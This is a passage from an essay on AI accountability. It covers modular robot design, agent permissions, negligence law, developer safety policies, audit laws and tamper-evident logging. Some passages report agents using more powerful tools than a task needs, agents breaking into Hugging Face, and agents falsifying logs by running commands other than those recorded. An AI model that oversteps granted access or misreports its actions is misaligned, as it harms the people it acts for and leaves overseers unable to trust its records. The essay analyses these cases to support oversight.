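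Bryson and Theodorou claim that such limits are practical even for products that learn. They write that "it is not hard to ring fence" the parts of a system that its own learning can alter. Their main evidence is a method Bryson developed for robots in her doctoral research, completed in 2001.

### Dividing a robot into modules

Bryson's method, Behaviour Oriented Design, builds on the work of the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Earlier researchers had tried to describe the whole world in logic and have the robot calculate the best action. Brooks began with the actions a robot had to perform and gave each one only the perception it needed. His robots were the first to move at animal-like speeds, but their separate parts were hard to coordinate, and he left out learning because he thought it too risky. Behaviour Oriented Design allows learning inside chosen modules and adds an explicit order of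 priorities to settle conflicts between them.

An engineer starts by listing what the system needs to know. For each item, she decides how to store it, whether it has to change while the product is in use, and which actions depend on it. The delivery robot that ran into the cyclist might have had these modules:

| Module | Does it learn in use? | What it receives | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
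| Street map | No | Updates from a map supplier | Nothing; it suggests routes |
| Crowding | Yes | Reports of how busy each pavement is | Nothing; it adjusts the suggested routes |
| Obstacle detection | No; engineers train it before release | Camera images and distance readings | Nothing; it reports what is ahead |
| Driving | Only how hard to brake on wet ground | Routes and obstacle reports | Wheels and brakes, up to 6 km/h |
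| Parcel locker | No | The customer's code | The lid |

If a street festival leads the crowding module to treat a quiet road as permanently busy, the robot takes a longer route and the customer's dinner arrives cold. The module can't drive the robot into anyone, because it has no access to the wheels. The engineer can promise this without knowing what the module has learned, which is why the method is useful for accountability. The driving module's learning does affect the brakes, so the engineer would have to set a minimum braking force that learning could not reduce.

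Such restrictions also speed up learning, as they do in animals. Pigeons can learn to peck for food and to flap their wings to escape a shock, but they can't learn to flap for food or peck to avoid a shock. Evolution has already narrowed the range of actions they search through for each goal. Similarly, a program that learns chess has no representation of its own power switch, so it can't learn to protect the switch.

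The table's last column lists access permissions. Bryson and Theodorou consider such permissions a standard part of design, partly because a manufacturer pays for every sensor and motor and so leaves out the ones a robot doesn't need. That incentive is much weaker for software. Giving a program access to a whole email account costs nothing extra, while restricting it to one folder takes time.

### Putting the priorities in order

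Two modules may call for different actions from the robot. Bryson resolves these conflicts with a POSH (Parallel-rooted, Ordered, Slip-stack Hierarchical) plan, which ranks the robot's goals. Video game developers use a similar structure called a behaviour tree. Each top-level goal in a POSH plan is called a "drive" and has a condition that activates it. Below each drive, the plan ranks the steps that could achieve the goal. Some of these steps are fixed sequences, such as stopping, flashing the lights and waiting. The lowest level contains single actions and the sensor readings that trigger them.

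The delivery robot's plan could have five drives:

1. If anything is within a metre ahead, stop.
2. If a wheel is stuck, switch off the motor and call for help.
3. If the battery is below 20%, return to base.
4. If there is a parcel on board, deliver it.
5. Otherwise, wait beside a wall.

The planner, the part of the program that checks this list, finds the highest drive whose condition is true, does a little work on it, and checks again, hundreds or thousands of times a second. At 500 checks a second, a robot moving at 6 km/h travels about 3 millimetres between checks. If a cyclist crosses its path halfway through a delivery, the first drive takes over at the next check. The delivery drive keeps its place and resumes when the path is clear.

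Anyone can read such a list and object to it. A safety inspector could ask why the robot tries to get home on a low battery before it checks whether it is blocking a wheelchair ramp, and the firm would have to name whoever decided that. The list also helps divide responsibility between firms, because engineers can use the same modules to build robots with quite different goals. The manufacturer can then answer for the modules, and a hospital or courier that sets its own priorities can answer for the order of those priorities.

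A product can apply its priority list only to what its sensors and software report. Uber's test car kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg, so even with a rule to stop for pedestrians at the top of its list, the car might have applied the rule too late.

### Can people see what the robot is doing?

Bryson's group at the University of Bath tested whether showing people a robot's priorities helps them understand it. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) used a small tracked robot that searches for people, as a rescue robot might after a building collapse. It had six drives, ranked from highest to lowest priority: sleep, protect its motors, look ahead while moving, detect a human, back away from nearby obstacles, and roam. Although sleep ranked highest, its priority started very low and rose over time. The robot could sleep only near an obstacle,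 so that nobody would trip over it in the middle of the floor.

In one experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot. About half also saw a diagram of its plan, in which each drive lit up as it became active. In the other, 55 adults at a science centre in Bristol watched the robot in person, with the display switched on for some and off for others. Everyone then explained in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A researcher who didn't know which group each person was in scored the answers from 0 to 6.

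| | Video, no display | Video, display | In person, no display | In person, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of explanation (0–6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood its objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said it was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rated intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The gain in accuracy was large in both experiments and very unlikely to be due to chance. The display also made video viewers more likely to say that the robot was thinking, but that difference was only just significant and did not clearly recur in person. Bryson and Theodorou later wrote that people rated the robot as more intelligent when they saw the display, but neither of these experiments found a significant difference in those ratings. In a follow-up, *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot speak its choices aloud, which improved understanding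 about as much as the display did.

Even with the display, people scored little more than half marks. Some participants with science degrees thought the robot was making a 3D map of the area or looking for certain colours. The experiments also measured how well people understood the robot, not whether it was safe. A bystander who knows that a robot is about to reverse can step aside, but a display can't show whether the robot will always stay within its limits.

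People might find it harder to see a more human-looking robot as a machine with a list of priorities. *Effects of Transparency in Humanoid Robots* (Mellmann, Arbuzova and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot study with Pepper, a humanoid robot, and suggests that people may attribute more agency to the robot when it displays its goals. Bryson, who worked on the study, later summarised it as showing that the display improved understanding and made the robot seem less autonomous and more under human control. Both descriptions could be correct, because agency and autonomy are different. Pilot results can't settle whether a display makes people more likely to hold the maker responsible.

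### Why a language model is different

The claim that learning is easy to isolate was about systems like these robots. It also holds in a narrow sense for large language models. A developer normally fixes a model's weights before release, so users can't permanently change them by talking to it. But by then the model has learned almost everything it does, and no engineer divided that learning into modules.

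*Human Control of Machine Intelligence*, a 2018 report from BOKU, a university in Vienna, records Bryson telling an audience there that every aspect of an artefact follows from human design decisions. This is almost literally true of the delivery robot, because someone typed in the figure of one metre. The makers of a language model chose its data and objective, but nobody chose most of its individual behaviours.

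An engineer also cannot easily find those habits afterwards. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a leading explanation called superposition. A model seems to store many more concepts than it has neurons (the small units that do its calculations), so one neuron may help represent dozens or hundreds of unrelated concepts. The theory may be wrong, but if it is right, an engineer who alters one neuron to remove a fault may also alter many things she wanted to keep. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that the effects are difficult to predict.

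Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, looked for separate parts that handle different academic subjects in three fairly small language models. They measured how strongly 939,008 neurons responded to four groups of subjects and found none with more than 60% of its activity in one group. However, a simple program could usually tell from the model's overall activity which subject a question was about. A developer could therefore tell that the pharmacy's chatbot was dealing with a medical question, but would have no obvious "medical part" to remove.

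Languages and computer code were more separate, with around 1% of neurons passing the same threshold. But when Armstrong and colleagues switched off the 2% of neurons most closely tied to code, the models also got worse at mathematical word problems, by 16 to 24 percentage points more than when they switched off a random 2%. An engineer who removed a model's ability to write code would therefore also make it worse at mathematics.

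Some evidence suggests that large language models are more orderly than this. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, the physical world and social situations. In six large models, tasks of the same kind relied on overlapping parts of the model more than tasks of different kinds did. The pattern was much weaker in GPT-2, an old model that fails most of the tasks. Models may therefore become more modular as they grow larger and more capable, which could eventually help engineers. But these divisions emerged in training, so an engineer has to discover them and check that they are complete. The robot's engineer, by contrast, knows that the crowding module can't reach the wheels because she never connected them.

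Developers can still make bad behaviour less likely by training a model to refuse certain requests and giving it standing instructions. But while ordinary code checks the first line of a POSH plan before the robot does anything else, an instruction such as "never let a flat fall below 8°C" only influences a language model's output, along with all the other text the model has been given.

### Agents that choose their own route

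An AI agent chooses which of its tools to use, and if it ignores an instruction it may take an unwanted action, where a chatbot would only produce bad text. Under the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security, a person or program should have only the access a job requires. Organisations seldom follow it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of cloud services in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Excess access has survived partly because most people never use it, but an agent that tries many ways of completing a task might.

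The same paper gives the example of a programmer who lets an agent use GitHub, a site for storing code, through a common kind of access key. The agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the programmer can access. The programmer may have wanted it only to fix a spelling mistake in one project.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents use more access than they need. They gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each of which could be done with any of six tools, three narrow and three more powerful. To answer a question about someone's calendar, for example, an agent could use a tool that read only the calendar or one that also opened emails and files. Six models used a powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones in more than 30% of tasks. The worst did so in 64.9%, while three models did so in less than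 10%.

Yang and colleagues sometimes made the narrow tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and this made agents more likely to use powerful ones. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, but did so in 13 after one narrow tool had failed and in 35 after two had. Some of this is ordinary persistence, since a person might also try a more powerful tool after two failures. It is still a problem for anyone who has promised that the agent will read only the calendar. Instructions to prefer narrow tools gave limited protection once errors occurred, while extra training reduced the behaviour substantially.

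It isn't always clear what an agent is allowed to do. *OverAct* (2026), which measures how often agents retrieve private data they don't need, treats a tool as necessary only if the user's literal words require it. Someone who asks an agent to arrange dinner with a friend hasn't literally asked it to read their messages, but may be pleased if it does and learns that the friend is vegetarian. *OverAct* acknowledges that going beyond the literal request isn't always harmful or unwelcome. A seller that wants to promise a limit has to decide in advance what its agent may do in such cases, and tell its customers.

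Agents also exceeded their permitted scope outside simulations in 2026, most seriously when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Instructing an agent to stay within its task is therefore not enough on its own.

### Limits outside the model

Bryson and Theodorou's method can still work if the engineer treats the whole language model as one module. They allow a module to contain a machine-learning system or a service rented from another company. The engineer doesn't need to know what happens inside the model if ordinary software checks every command the model produces.

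| Limit | In the heating example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent can adjust radiators but can't open tenants' records, and the valves reject any setting below 8°C without approval | It could leave an elderly tenant at 9°C |
| Spending | It can order up to €200 of repairs a day | It could waste €200 every day |
| Network access | It can reach only the heating controls and a weather service | A wrong forecast could mislead it |
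| Time | Its access ends each morning unless the agency renews it, and it can change at most ten flats an hour | It could make ten bad changes before anyone notices |

Outside limits such as the hourly cap are worth having even when they don't prevent the mistake. Suppose the 8°C rule failed and a bad update made the agent turn off the heating in all 300 flats. At €40,000 for each flood, the worst case would be €12 million. If someone noticed within an hour, the cap would limit the damage to €400,000.

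Expiry dates matter because a company can approve every action correctly and still leave an agent with too much access. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each action and keeping access to a minimum for as long as a permission lasts. A plumber may use a key properly, but the agency should still ask for it back once the job is done.

Matching permissions to each task is harder in a large organisation. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) points out that companies grant permissions by role and change them slowly, while an agent's tasks may change every hour. The paper concludes that permissions for each task are "not achievable in real systems", so agents must learn to respect their assignments even when nothing stops them. That may be true when dozens of agents share one company's systems, but it is too pessimistic for the heating agent, which does the same job every night.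 Even in a large company, permissions that are somewhat too broad are better than access to everything.

It is still unclear how well these limits hold against an agent that is good at finding ways around obstacles. The software that enforces them can have faults, and several permitted actions can combine to cause harm. For example, an agent that can read customer records and send emails could leak the records using only the tools it was allowed to use. Engineers have to think of more of these combinations as agents become able to do more.

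### Whether to release it anyway

Bryson regards AI systems as ordinary engineering. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, a keynote at a conference on AI agents, Bryson (2026) said that people experienced in building such systems could only "gape in horror" as users gave passwords and credit cards to systems nobody had validated. In her slides, she describes a chatbot companion as a large model derived from human culture, with a memory for each user and "guardrails" designed and trained to suppress bad outputs. She calls the companion "by no means autonomous" and says that systems engineering is obligatory for every artefact, including AI.

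This is a good argument about who should be held responsible, because a company that trained the model and designed the guardrails can't claim that the product made itself. It is weaker support for the 2019 claim that engineers could keep the model within the limits they expected, because they can build a language model without being able to predict what it will do.

A stricter rule would forbid developers to release any system whose limits they can't demonstrate. In Europe, an installer already can't sell a lift without first showing that its brakes hold. The case for the rule is strongest when nobody can undo the harm. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) notes that agents already delete databases and advise patients, and that people can't simply take back a wrong output. A company that releases such a system and pays for the damage later is experimenting on people without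 their consent.

If the rule covered everything a language model might say or do, it would ban nearly all language models, including many that do little harm. It would also demand more than the due diligence that Bryson and Theodorou ask for. The rule makes more sense when it covers what a model can access, much as an employer can hire a new clerk without handing over the keys to the safe. Developers can show that a model has no access to something even when they can't show how it will behave.

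The heating agent's seller could test the 8°C limit in an afternoon by telling the agent to cool a test flat to 5°C and checking that the temperature doesn't fall below 8°C. It is hard to think of a comparable test for an agent that holds a company's email and bank passwords, so for now the company should not give it those passwords.

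## Judging whether a developer took enough care

Suppose a company gave an AI agent its email and bank passwords, and the agent sent a customer's money to a fraudster. Under Bryson and Theodorou's proposed test, the company should be liable unless it can show due diligence. Someone then has to decide how much care was enough. They can't require perfect care, because nobody can test a product forever, but they also can't accept whatever the company happened to do.

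Bryson and Theodorou judge developers by the standards of their field. They argue that organisations that introduce entirely new platforms can be held accountable "to a point" for the damage people do with them, and they set that point by "demonstrated community standards of good practice". If most companies refuse to sell access to their users' data because it seems clearly wrong, a court can apply that sector standard to the few that do sell it. They add that the law routinely expects more of large organisations because of their position of leadership.

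Programmers already know some of these standards. A revision control system records who changed a program and when. A careful team also gives each developer a separate login, writes down the reason for each change, and notes which software libraries and training data it used. Bryson and Theodorou complain of a "scandalous disregard" for where libraries and data come from, and see no technical reason why the law couldn't require better.

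### What a court asks

In a negligence case, unlike one under strict product liability, a court asks whether the defendant was careless. It usually considers whether the harm was foreseeable, which precautions existed, what they would have cost, and what others in the same business did. An auditor can ask the same questions before anyone is hurt.

When the heating agent let the pipes freeze in an empty flat, the harm was foreseeable. Anyone who manages buildings knows that pipes freeze in January, even if nobody could have predicted which flat or which night. Setting a minimum temperature was a known precaution, since ordinary thermostats have had frost settings for decades. It would have cost the seller €5,000, while a single flood costs €40,000. If rival sellers had set a minimum temperature, this seller would struggle to explain why it hadn't. If none of them had, it could at least argue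 that it had followed normal practice.

The court has to judge the seller by what the seller could have known before the flood. This is hard because people who know that a pipe burst tend to think anyone could have foreseen it. Dated test results and logs from before the accident therefore help an honest seller as much as they help the neighbour.

### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to make this judgement precise is the American judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge called the *Anna C* had broken loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sunk with its cargo of flour. The employee who looked after it had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to save the barge.

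Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of taking the precaution (B), the probability of the accident without it (P), and the size of the loss (L). The owner was careless if B was less than P × L. Hand concluded that it was fair to expect someone to be aboard during daylight working hours.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the more useful comparison is between the burden and the reduction in expected loss. A precaution is owed if:

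B < (probability without it − probability with it) × L

Suppose a developer could spend €2 million on extra testing before it releases an agent. Without the testing, there is a 30% chance of harm that would cost €10 million.

| | Testing works well | Testing works less well |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm without testing | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of harm with testing | 5% | 15% |
| Reduction in expected loss | 25% × €10m = €2.5m | 15% × €10m = €1.5m |
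| Cost of testing | €2m | €2m |
| Is the testing owed? | Yes | No |

Skipping testing was careless if it would have reduced the chance of harm to below 10%, but not otherwise. For a new AI system, nobody has measured how much testing reduces that chance. Lift makers can learn from generations of accidents, but a new model has no history, and the next update may change how it behaves. Two honest experts could easily estimate the chance of harm after testing at 5% and 15%, and the verdict would depend on which one the court believed.

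Hand acknowledged in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that the cost of care was the only one of the three factors anyone could ever estimate in figures, and that often even this was impossible.

Developers can measure some risks, though. The pharmacy in the earlier example could ask its chatbot 1,000 questions about children's doses and have a pharmacist check the answers. If none were wrong, it could be about 95% confident that the true error rate for questions of that kind was below 0.3%. This works for mistakes that are common or easy to reproduce, but not for rare disasters. If the possible loss were €1 billion instead of €10 million, a developer would owe the same €2 million of testing if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. No developer could measure such a small change in the chance of something that has never happened.

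When nobody knows the probabilities, the outcome of a case depends largely on who has the burden of proof. An injured person who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness, so a developer can benefit from never having measured the risk. Bryson and Theodorou put the burden on the maker, which reverses the incentive, because a developer that never estimated the risk could hardly claim to have weighed it against the cost. The formula is probably most useful before release, as a reason to make the developer write down its estimates, who made them, and on what evidence.

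### Why common practice is not a full defence

The heating agent's seller might say that none of its competitors set a minimum temperature either. Hand dealt with this argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs, including the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Other tugs on the route had heard storm warnings on the radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers.

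Most tug owners did not supply radios. Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a reliable set was cheap and would have kept the tugs in port. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must have the last word on what care requires. Common practice is still evidence of what counts as enough care. If a whole industry takes a precaution, a company that skips it needs a good reason, and if nobody takes it, it may be impractical. But a company isn't excused just because the rest of its industry is careless too.

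Bryson and Theodorou's phrase fits with this as long as "good practice" doesn't mean "common practice". They would hold companies liable for obviously poor conduct even though they say it is widespread. Their test is less helpful when the community has not yet worked out what good practice is.

That is a particular problem for the most capable AI models, because only a few companies train them. Each writes its own safety policy, and each has a reason not to be the first to adopt an expensive precaution. A court that asked what a careful developer does would hear mostly from current or former employees of the defendant's rivals. It could get better evidence from neighbouring fields, as Hand did when he looked at what radios cost. Computer security had the principle of least privilege long before AI agents existed, so the company that gave its agent the bank password could not excuse itself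 by saying that everyone who used agents did the same.

### A safety policy that changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example of a company writing the standard for its own conduct. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks from its AI systems. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections required at each, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

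Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and rules for reviews by outsiders. Anthropic said it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it, and that the changes would keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The case for dropping an unconditional pause is that a developer that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it, leaving the public no safer.

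The newsletter Transformer headlined its account "The end of voluntary pauses". Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, he replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy. In earlier versions, the company had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself.

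Karnofsky is right that Anthropic had reserved the power to change its policy, but that is also the strongest reason not to treat such a policy as the measure of due care. Outsiders can see fairly easily whether a company has paused, but it is much harder for them to see whether its lead over a competitor is "significant", especially when the company is the one judging. The old promise to pause also mattered most when the company had the most to lose by pausing, which is when a competitor is close behind.

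Anthropic lists four more versions of the policy after February, all between 2 April and 8 July, so five versions were in force within five months. Frequent revision can be reasonable, since a company should update its rules when it learns something. But anyone judging a release has to compare it with the version in force on the day of the release, and ask why any later version was weaker.

A rule can still matter in court after the developer abandons it. A developer that once promised a precaution will find it harder to argue that the precaution was impossible or that nobody had thought of it. American courts generally treat a company's internal rules as evidence of what care requires, not as the legal standard itself. Companies would soon stop making ambitious promises if each one became a legal duty.

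### Standards from outside the company

A technical standard is the least intrusive alternative. Engineers, companies and public bodies agree on a document, and anyone can compare a developer's work with it. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation should manage AI, including how it assigns roles and assesses risks. A court can use it as a benchmark that the defendant did not write alone. But it mainly covers management, so a company could follow it well and still release a chatbot that gets children's doses wrong. Also, the people with the time and knowledge to write such standards often work for the companies that will have to follow them.

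Architecture combines standards with licences and inspections. In the United States, a licensed architect or engineer generally has to approve the plans for a large building. Inspectors then visit at fixed stages, so they can see the foundations before concrete covers them, and nobody may move in until the building passes. An equivalent for AI would include inspecting the training data before training begins and the finished model before release.

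A licence gives an engineer a stronger reason to refuse a bad order, because approving an untested model could lose her the right to practise as well as her job. But language models have no equivalent of a building code, so an inspector would have little to enforce. Developers may also update a model every few weeks, so an inspection would go out of date much sooner than a building inspection does. A badly designed licence could encourage people to blame individual programmers for what their organisations do, which Bryson and Theodorou warn against.

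Their example of large-scale inspection is Apple's app store. They write that Apple checks the work of those who want to sell software for the iPhone and still makes plenty of money, even though checking the work of every programmer in the world sounds impossible. The method works because Apple decides which apps to admit and can remove them later. It is less suited to AI. A reviewer sees the finished app but not how the developer made it, and if the app relies on a model running elsewhere, its behaviour can change the day after the review. The largest AI developers also sell directly from their own websites, without going through a store. Even for phone apps, the reviewer is a private company that competes with some of the apps it reviews.

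### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Legislators have begun to rely on auditors. In July 2026 Illinois became the third American state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that Illinois is the first to require an independent audit every year. Six technology companies have also accepted outside auditors under a voluntary White House accord.

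The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit rule to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, such a developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company identifies and reduces "catastrophic risk", which means a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The pharmacy's chatbot and the heating agent would fall far short of this definition.

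The developer may change its framework, but if the change is material it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is a sensible way to handle policies that companies write for themselves, because companies can revise them as they learn, and the public can see if they weaken them.

SB 813, one of two laws California passed in September, requires a state agency to draw up rules by 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Nobody has to hire one, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the final text. The office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

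Under AB 1405, nobody may sell or conduct an audit after 1 January 2029 of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law unless they have joined a public register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
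| Must the developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 if it is large enough | No | No |
| Who may do it? | A competent third party; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Organisations can apply for state designation | Registered auditors only, from 2029 |
| Who may pay? | The developer, but not according to the result | The company under assessment, at market rates and not according to the result | The company under audit, if the fee is reasonable |
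| Who receives the findings? | The public and the state, with redactions | The state receives yearly reports on methods, not on each audit | The company under audit |

SB 813 also covers how courts should treat an audit. When legislators first proposed it in 2025, the law firm Pillsbury reported that certification would give developers "a powerful affirmative defense" against some civil claims. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. This is much the same position that Hand took on custom. A developer can use such an audit as evidence of care, but the injured person can still argue that the auditor missed something obvious.

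Business groups objected that AI auditing lacks objective standards. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature" for this reason and that a register of auditors would create distrust, according to Citizen Portal, which covers public meetings. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, told them that businesses could not function without audited accounts and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI.

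Bennett had a point about the standards. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Illinois requires "generally accepted auditing standards", but none yet exist specifically for catastrophic risks from AI, and the state's first audits are due a year before California's register opens. But delaying audits until there are standards could take a long time, because auditors develop much of their method by doing audits and comparing results. Courts should give the early reports less weight than they would give a financial audit.

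### What an auditor can check

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for hacking ability and to let a risk officer stop a launch. An auditor can check whether the developer ran the test before the launch and on the version it released. She can also repeat part of the test, and ask the risk officer whether he has ever delayed a launch and what happened to him afterwards. Illinois requires a detailed assessment of whether the senior people responsible have real power, and a description of any material departure from the rules.

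She will find it much harder to tell whether the test was any good. A model might pass because it can't hack, or because the testers gave it the wrong tools. The Illinois audit also concerns compliance with a law that lets each developer set the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. A developer could choose a threshold that no model would reach, follow its framework and receive a clean report.

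The auditor's access limits what she can find. The Illinois Act entitles her to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer may make her read them on its premises and may restrict her from taking notes or copies. These restrictions protect trade secrets and make a dangerous model harder to steal, but they also make a critical finding harder to defend months later. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, but only has to give the state a redacted copy. AB 1405 includes a useful safeguard, which requires the auditor to list anything within the audit's scope that she could not examine.

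All three laws let the audited company pay, so AI auditors will have the same incentive to keep quiet about problems as auditors of company accounts. Banning fees that depend on the result does not remove that incentive. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experiment, published in 2013, some factories instead received a randomly chosen auditor paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Judging an AI model is harder than measuring smoke, but the method does not depend on what is being audited. Illinois could collect a fee from each large developer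 and choose the auditor itself.

The prospect of a job can compromise an auditor, just as fees can. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and join the company a few days later.

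Developers can also employ internal auditors. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue that internal auditing has received comparatively little attention, although it could give developers sustained, evidence-based oversight. An internal auditor works at the company all year and knows whom to ask, but depends on the company for a salary. She can find problems early if she reports to the board rather than the head of product, and an outside auditor can then check whether anyone acted on her findings.

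Paper compliance means that a company produces the documents without doing the work. A risk assessment might be dated two days after the launch, or repeat last year's text with a new model's name. Every model might pass every test. The risk officer might have approved a 200-page report eleven minutes after receiving it. The inspection log of the Lisbon funicular may be a real example of paper compliance.

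An auditor can check whether a developer's safety review has ever changed a decision. If the developer has released 20 models and the review has never delayed one, restricted one or sent one back for more work, either all 20 were unusually safe or the review has no influence. The auditor should also choose which launches to examine, because a company asked for an example will offer its best. She can properly examine a launch from 18 months ago only if the developer has kept the test results, the model it tested and the messages in which people decided to go ahead.

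## Keeping records and reporting failures

Missing records are an inconvenience in an audit, but they can determine who has to pay after an accident. By then the engineers may have left the company or forgotten what they did, so the records have to be good enough for someone who wasn't involved to work out what happened without their help.

For an AI product, the stranger needs to know:

- who changed the code, and why
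- which data and which version of the model the product used
- what the product received
- what it did
- under whose authority it acted
- whom anyone warned, and when

Revision control covers changes to the code, as long as programmers give honest reasons for them. The model is harder to track. A company that rents one may see only a product name, which can stay the same when the supplier changes the model. The company should log the dated version number, and the supplier should keep a copy of every version it replaces. The log also has to contain the actual output, because a language model's output is usually partly random and a saved copy may not reproduce a mistake.

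### A specimen log entry

The heating agent may spend up to €200 a day on repairs. Suppose it orders a new radiator valve at two in the morning. A useful entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry and time | No. 48,213; 14 January 2027, 02:14:07 UTC |
| Versions | Agent software 3.2; model version of 6 January; standing instructions, version 18 |
| Task | Keep flat 114 above 8°C |
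| Received | Valve 114-B ignored three commands; room at 9.1°C; forecast −6°C; supplier's price list, copy saved |
| Action | Ordered one type K valve for €85; supplier accepted, order 7719 |
| Authority | Repairs permission from the agency's maintenance manager, granted 2 January, expires 31 January |
| Checks | €60 already spent today; total of €145 is within the €200 limit; no approval needed |
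| Warning sent | Email to the maintenance manager, 02:14:09 |
| Agent's stated reason (unverified) | "Valve appears to be stuck" |
| Fingerprint of entry 48,212 | 7c1e 90b4 … |

A later entry would record that the manager opened the email at 07:52. If the valve was the wrong type and the pipes froze, the neighbour's lawyer could compare the order with the saved price list. The supplier would have to explain an error in the list, while the seller or developer would have to explain why the agent misread a correct one. If the manager read the warning that morning but sent nobody to the flat until evening, he would have to explain the delay.

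### Storage, privacy and tampering

Each of the agent's 12,000 changes a day would need an entry. If an entry took two kilobytes, a year's log would be about 9 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick, so cost is a poor excuse for deleting it.

Privacy is a good reason not to keep detailed records indefinitely. A record of when a tenant turns up her heating shows when she comes home and when she goes away, which a burglar could exploit. The agency could keep ordinary entries for two years, in case complaints come late, and then reduce them to monthly totals. After an accident, it should keep every relevant entry until the dispute is over.

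The agency can also limit who reads which parts of the log. The seller's engineers need to see valves and commands but not tenants' names, so the log can replace names with codes and the agency can keep the key. A tenant should be able to see the entries for her own flat, and a court or investigator may need to see all of them. The agency should have its own copy in a format it can open, because otherwise the neighbour would need the seller's help to read evidence against it.

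The last line of the specimen makes tampering easier to detect. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a standard formula calculates from a text, and changing a single character produces a completely different code. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(contents of entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

Anyone who changed €85 to €58 in entry 48,213 would have to recalculate every later fingerprint. The seller runs the log and could do this in seconds, so it should send the latest fingerprint every hour to an outsider, such as the agency's insurer. The seller could then secretly rewrite only the entries made since the last delivery.

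This method will also preserve a false entry, for example if a worker ticks off an inspection that never happened, as may have occurred on the Lisbon funicular. AI agents can create false entries too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from the agents connected with the Hugging Face break-in. In roughly 7% of them, agents had falsified part of the record by running a different command from the one recorded. The falsifications that METR found were small and obvious experiments. Still, the software that carries out an agent's commands should write the log, and the agent should have no access to the log.

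### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

The specimen marks the agent's reason as unverified because a language model produces explanations the same way it produces any other text. The explanation may sound plausible but have little to do with what caused the action.

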